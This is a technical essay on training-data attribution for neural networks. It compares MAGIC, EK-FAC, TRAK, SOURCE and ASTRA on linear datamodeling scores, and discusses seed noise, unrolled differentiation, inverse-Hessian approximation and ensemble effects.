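Ilyas and Engstrom designed their method, MAGIC, for a benchmark without seed noise. MAGIC differentiates the test loss through the whole training run, working backwards from the final model. At each step, it reloads the saved model parameters and the batch, records how a change in each example's weight at that step would alter the final test loss, and carries the derivative back to the previous step. An example's influence is the sum of its recorded effects over all steps. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such derivative yields predictions for every possible subset of the training data.

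Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with EK-FAC and TRAK by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same initial weights and data order. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on a ResNet-9, while the existing methods had about 0.25. On the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes caused by removing data. The EK-FAC and TRAK predictions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same axes.

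Seed noise can't explain this gap. All the methods were scored against the same retrained models, so they had the same noise ceiling. No estimator should consistently score above that ceiling, so MAGIC's score of 0.96 means the ceiling was at least about 0.96. By the attenuation formula, the noise-to-signal ratio λ was at most 0.09. Noise of that size could lower a score of 0.26 only to 0.25.

MAGIC also uses a derivative, taken through the actual training run, and it predicted the results of small removals almost perfectly, so using a derivative doesn't explain the gap either. Its LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, as one would expect from a linear approximation. EK-FAC and TRAK must therefore go wrong by calculating a different derivative, one that ignores the path of training and approximates the curvature.

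Part of that difference is legitimate, because EK-FAC and TRAK estimate effects on the average model, while this benchmark tests a single model. *MathaMAGICal* trained small language models on web text and arithmetic and scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings from any two runs had a Spearman correlation of at most 0.09. If the effects themselves varied that much between runs, a perfect estimator of the expected effect would score only about 0.3 on a single run, so 0.25 would be a good result.

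That calculation uses a number from a different kind of model, and Ilyas and Engstrom didn't measure how much effects varied between their runs. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and averaging the effects would show how well EK-FAC and TRAK predict the expected effect on this network. The result on Gemma-2B is harder to attribute to noise, since even a modestly accurate estimator of the expected effect should beat chance.

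### When the exact derivative fails

MAGIC's success depends on short or smooth training runs. The CIFAR-10 run took about 600 steps. *MathaMAGICal* applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps on a model with 86 million weights, and the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. At 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, but 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 10³⁸. 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the derivative kept the scores finite, but their LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance with 12 subsets each.

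The same method worked over short stretches of the same kind of training. On a larger model with 152 million weights, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in each of four 100-step windows. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when the window grew to 400 steps, although that test also used smaller batches.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled the randomness even more tightly. They deleted an example from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run exactly, and compared the change in test loss with estimates from unrolled differentiation. Earlier versions of this method assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most large models train with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, so they derived a version for AdamW. The table gives Spearman correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates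 they tried.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Estimator that assumes SGD | Estimator for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
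| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Deng and colleagues found that differences in numerical rounding, the only randomness left, contributed little. So a correlation below 0.1 can occur with almost no retraining noise. Matching the optimizer helped in every setting, and standard influence functions also leave out the optimizer.

The learning rate mattered at least as much on MNIST. Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the predicted change in the weights, which becomes less accurate as steps get larger and as more steps follow the deletion. A better curvature matrix wouldn't fix that. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that when training isn't smooth, no method that adds up the effects of individual examples can predict it well. For such runs, the expected effect may be easier to estimate than the run-specific one, because averaging over seeds smooths out the jumps.

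### Better estimates on an unchanged benchmark

Researchers have also improved influence functions without changing the benchmark. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced SOURCE, which removes the assumption that training has converged. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant on average within each. In the experiments, it needed six saved checkpoints instead of the weights from every step.

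With constant curvature, the effect of stopping early has a simple form. In a direction with curvature h, K steps with learning rate η cover this fraction of the shift that the influence function predicts:

1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ

SOURCE reduces the influence of directions in which training did not have time to move the weights. It can also handle training in several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. An ordinary influence function assumes that the final weights are optimal for the data from both stages, even if the model has forgotten some of what it learned in the first. SOURCE outperformed influence functions most clearly on unconverged models and multi-stage training, which is good evidence that assuming optimal final weights causes real errors.

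Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the error in approximating the inverse Hessian. EK-FAC is fast, but it treats the layers of a network as independent and makes further simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, and extra computing doesn't remove the resulting error. LiSSA has no such bias but may need thousands of steps to converge. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up an iteration like LiSSA's. Its first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and it usually converges within 200 steps.

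A comparison of ASTRA and EK-FAC on the standard LDS with random halves used the same damping for both. Influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over models often raised this to 0.6. For the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA and an ensemble. Both scores were computed against the same retrained models, so noise in retraining can't explain the increase.

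After correcting for the measured noise on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC would score about 0.33 and ensembled ASTRA about 0.78 if the benchmark averaged five seeds per subset. If it averaged 20, they would score about 0.27 and 0.65. Part of the remaining error comes from removing half of the data, since even MAGIC's exact derivative lost accuracy when 20% was removed.

These gains are compatible with the finding by Bae and colleagues that the solver contributed almost nothing to the mismatch. They ran LiSSA for 5,000 to 10,000 steps with five repeats and tuned its scaling for convergence, so their result applies to a carefully computed inverse. Wang and colleagues found that LiSSA-style iteration was very sensitive to its step size. The LDS also kept rising as the low-curvature directions converged, long after the high-curvature ones had settled. A poorly tuned or unconverged solver can therefore make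 influence functions look much worse than they would with an accurate inverse.

Wang and colleagues' result also limits the PBRF argument. Their benchmark retrains models on random halves of the data and averages over seeds. If influence functions described only small adjustments near one set of weights, a more accurate inverse probably wouldn't bring them so much closer to retraining.

### What an ensemble adds

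An attribution ensemble can raise the LDS by reducing the noise in the scores. It leaves their average over training runs unchanged, so the gain is limited by how well that average predicts the average effect.

Vary and colleagues use this to predict the LDS of a large ensemble from a small one. If c is the noise-to-signal ratio of one model's scores, going from K models to E multiplies the correlation by

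√((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E))

The estimate of c comes from the differences between pairs of models, in which the shared average cancels. Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured score on CIFAR-10 and a question-answering task, except for TRAK with a single model per score on CIFAR-10, which was so noisy that the forecast needed five models.

The formula can separate the two kinds of gain in Wang and colleagues' results. If ASTRA's rise from 0.5 to 0.6 came from an ensemble of ten models, then c was about 0.5, and an infinite ensemble would reach only 0.62. If EK-FAC's scores on CIFAR-10 had the same c, ten models would raise its 0.25 to about 0.30. The remaining rise to 0.6 would have to come from a better average prediction. Wang and colleagues found that EK-FAC gained less from ensembles than ASTRA did, so the inverse Hessian's share is larger still.

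An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, such as the one from EK-FAC's treatment of convolutional layers. It can also fail when influence scores are extremely noisy, as in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's tests, where they stayed unstable after averaging over 20 networks. Because an ensemble moves influence scores towards the expected effect, it may perform worse on a fixed-seed benchmark like Ilyas and Engstrom's.

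### Sorting the original findings

Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that influence functions become less accurate in deeper networks, usually need weight decay, vary in accuracy with the test example and fail on ImageNet. These findings need separate explanations.

Depth lowered the correlation on Iris even though retraining involved little randomness, so the mismatch must come from the estimator or from the difference between a damped formula and 7,500 steps of training. On the same networks, stochastic estimation did worse than the exact Hessian, and that gap is purely estimator error. The role of depth is still unclear for the larger image networks. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any of their five terms, and ASTRA's result on a nine-layer ResNet suggests that poor inverse Hessians account for part of the low scores for convolutional networks.

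The effect of weight decay is easier to explain on Iris, where without it an arbitrary damping value determined the estimate in flat directions. Bae and colleagues found that all five of their terms shrank as weight decay increased, so it reduces both the estimator's errors and the differences between what it estimates and what retraining measures. Weight decay's mixed effects on CIFAR-10 can't be separated from noise, because each correlation came from one test image and one retraining run per removed image.

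Noise alone could explain the dependence on the test image. Even a perfect estimator would produce roughly the range of 0.38 to 0.92 seen on the small MNIST network if λ varied from about 0.2 to 6 across test images. But the estimator's accuracy may also vary across images, and separating this effect from noise would take repeated retraining for each one.

The ImageNet result is also unresolved. The control run shows that the test losses drift enough to hide the effect of removing one training image, but the estimator also had to approximate the inverse Hessian of a large convolutional network, and such approximations tend to do badly. Bae and colleagues, Ilyas and Engstrom, and Wang and colleagues left ImageNet out of their experiments. Repeating the original test with ten seeds for each of the 50 removed images would take about as much compute as 25 full training runs per test image. Correlating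 the average effects from two sets of five seeds would either give a usable noise ceiling or show that λ is probably above 13, in which case the original correlations contain almost no information about the estimator.
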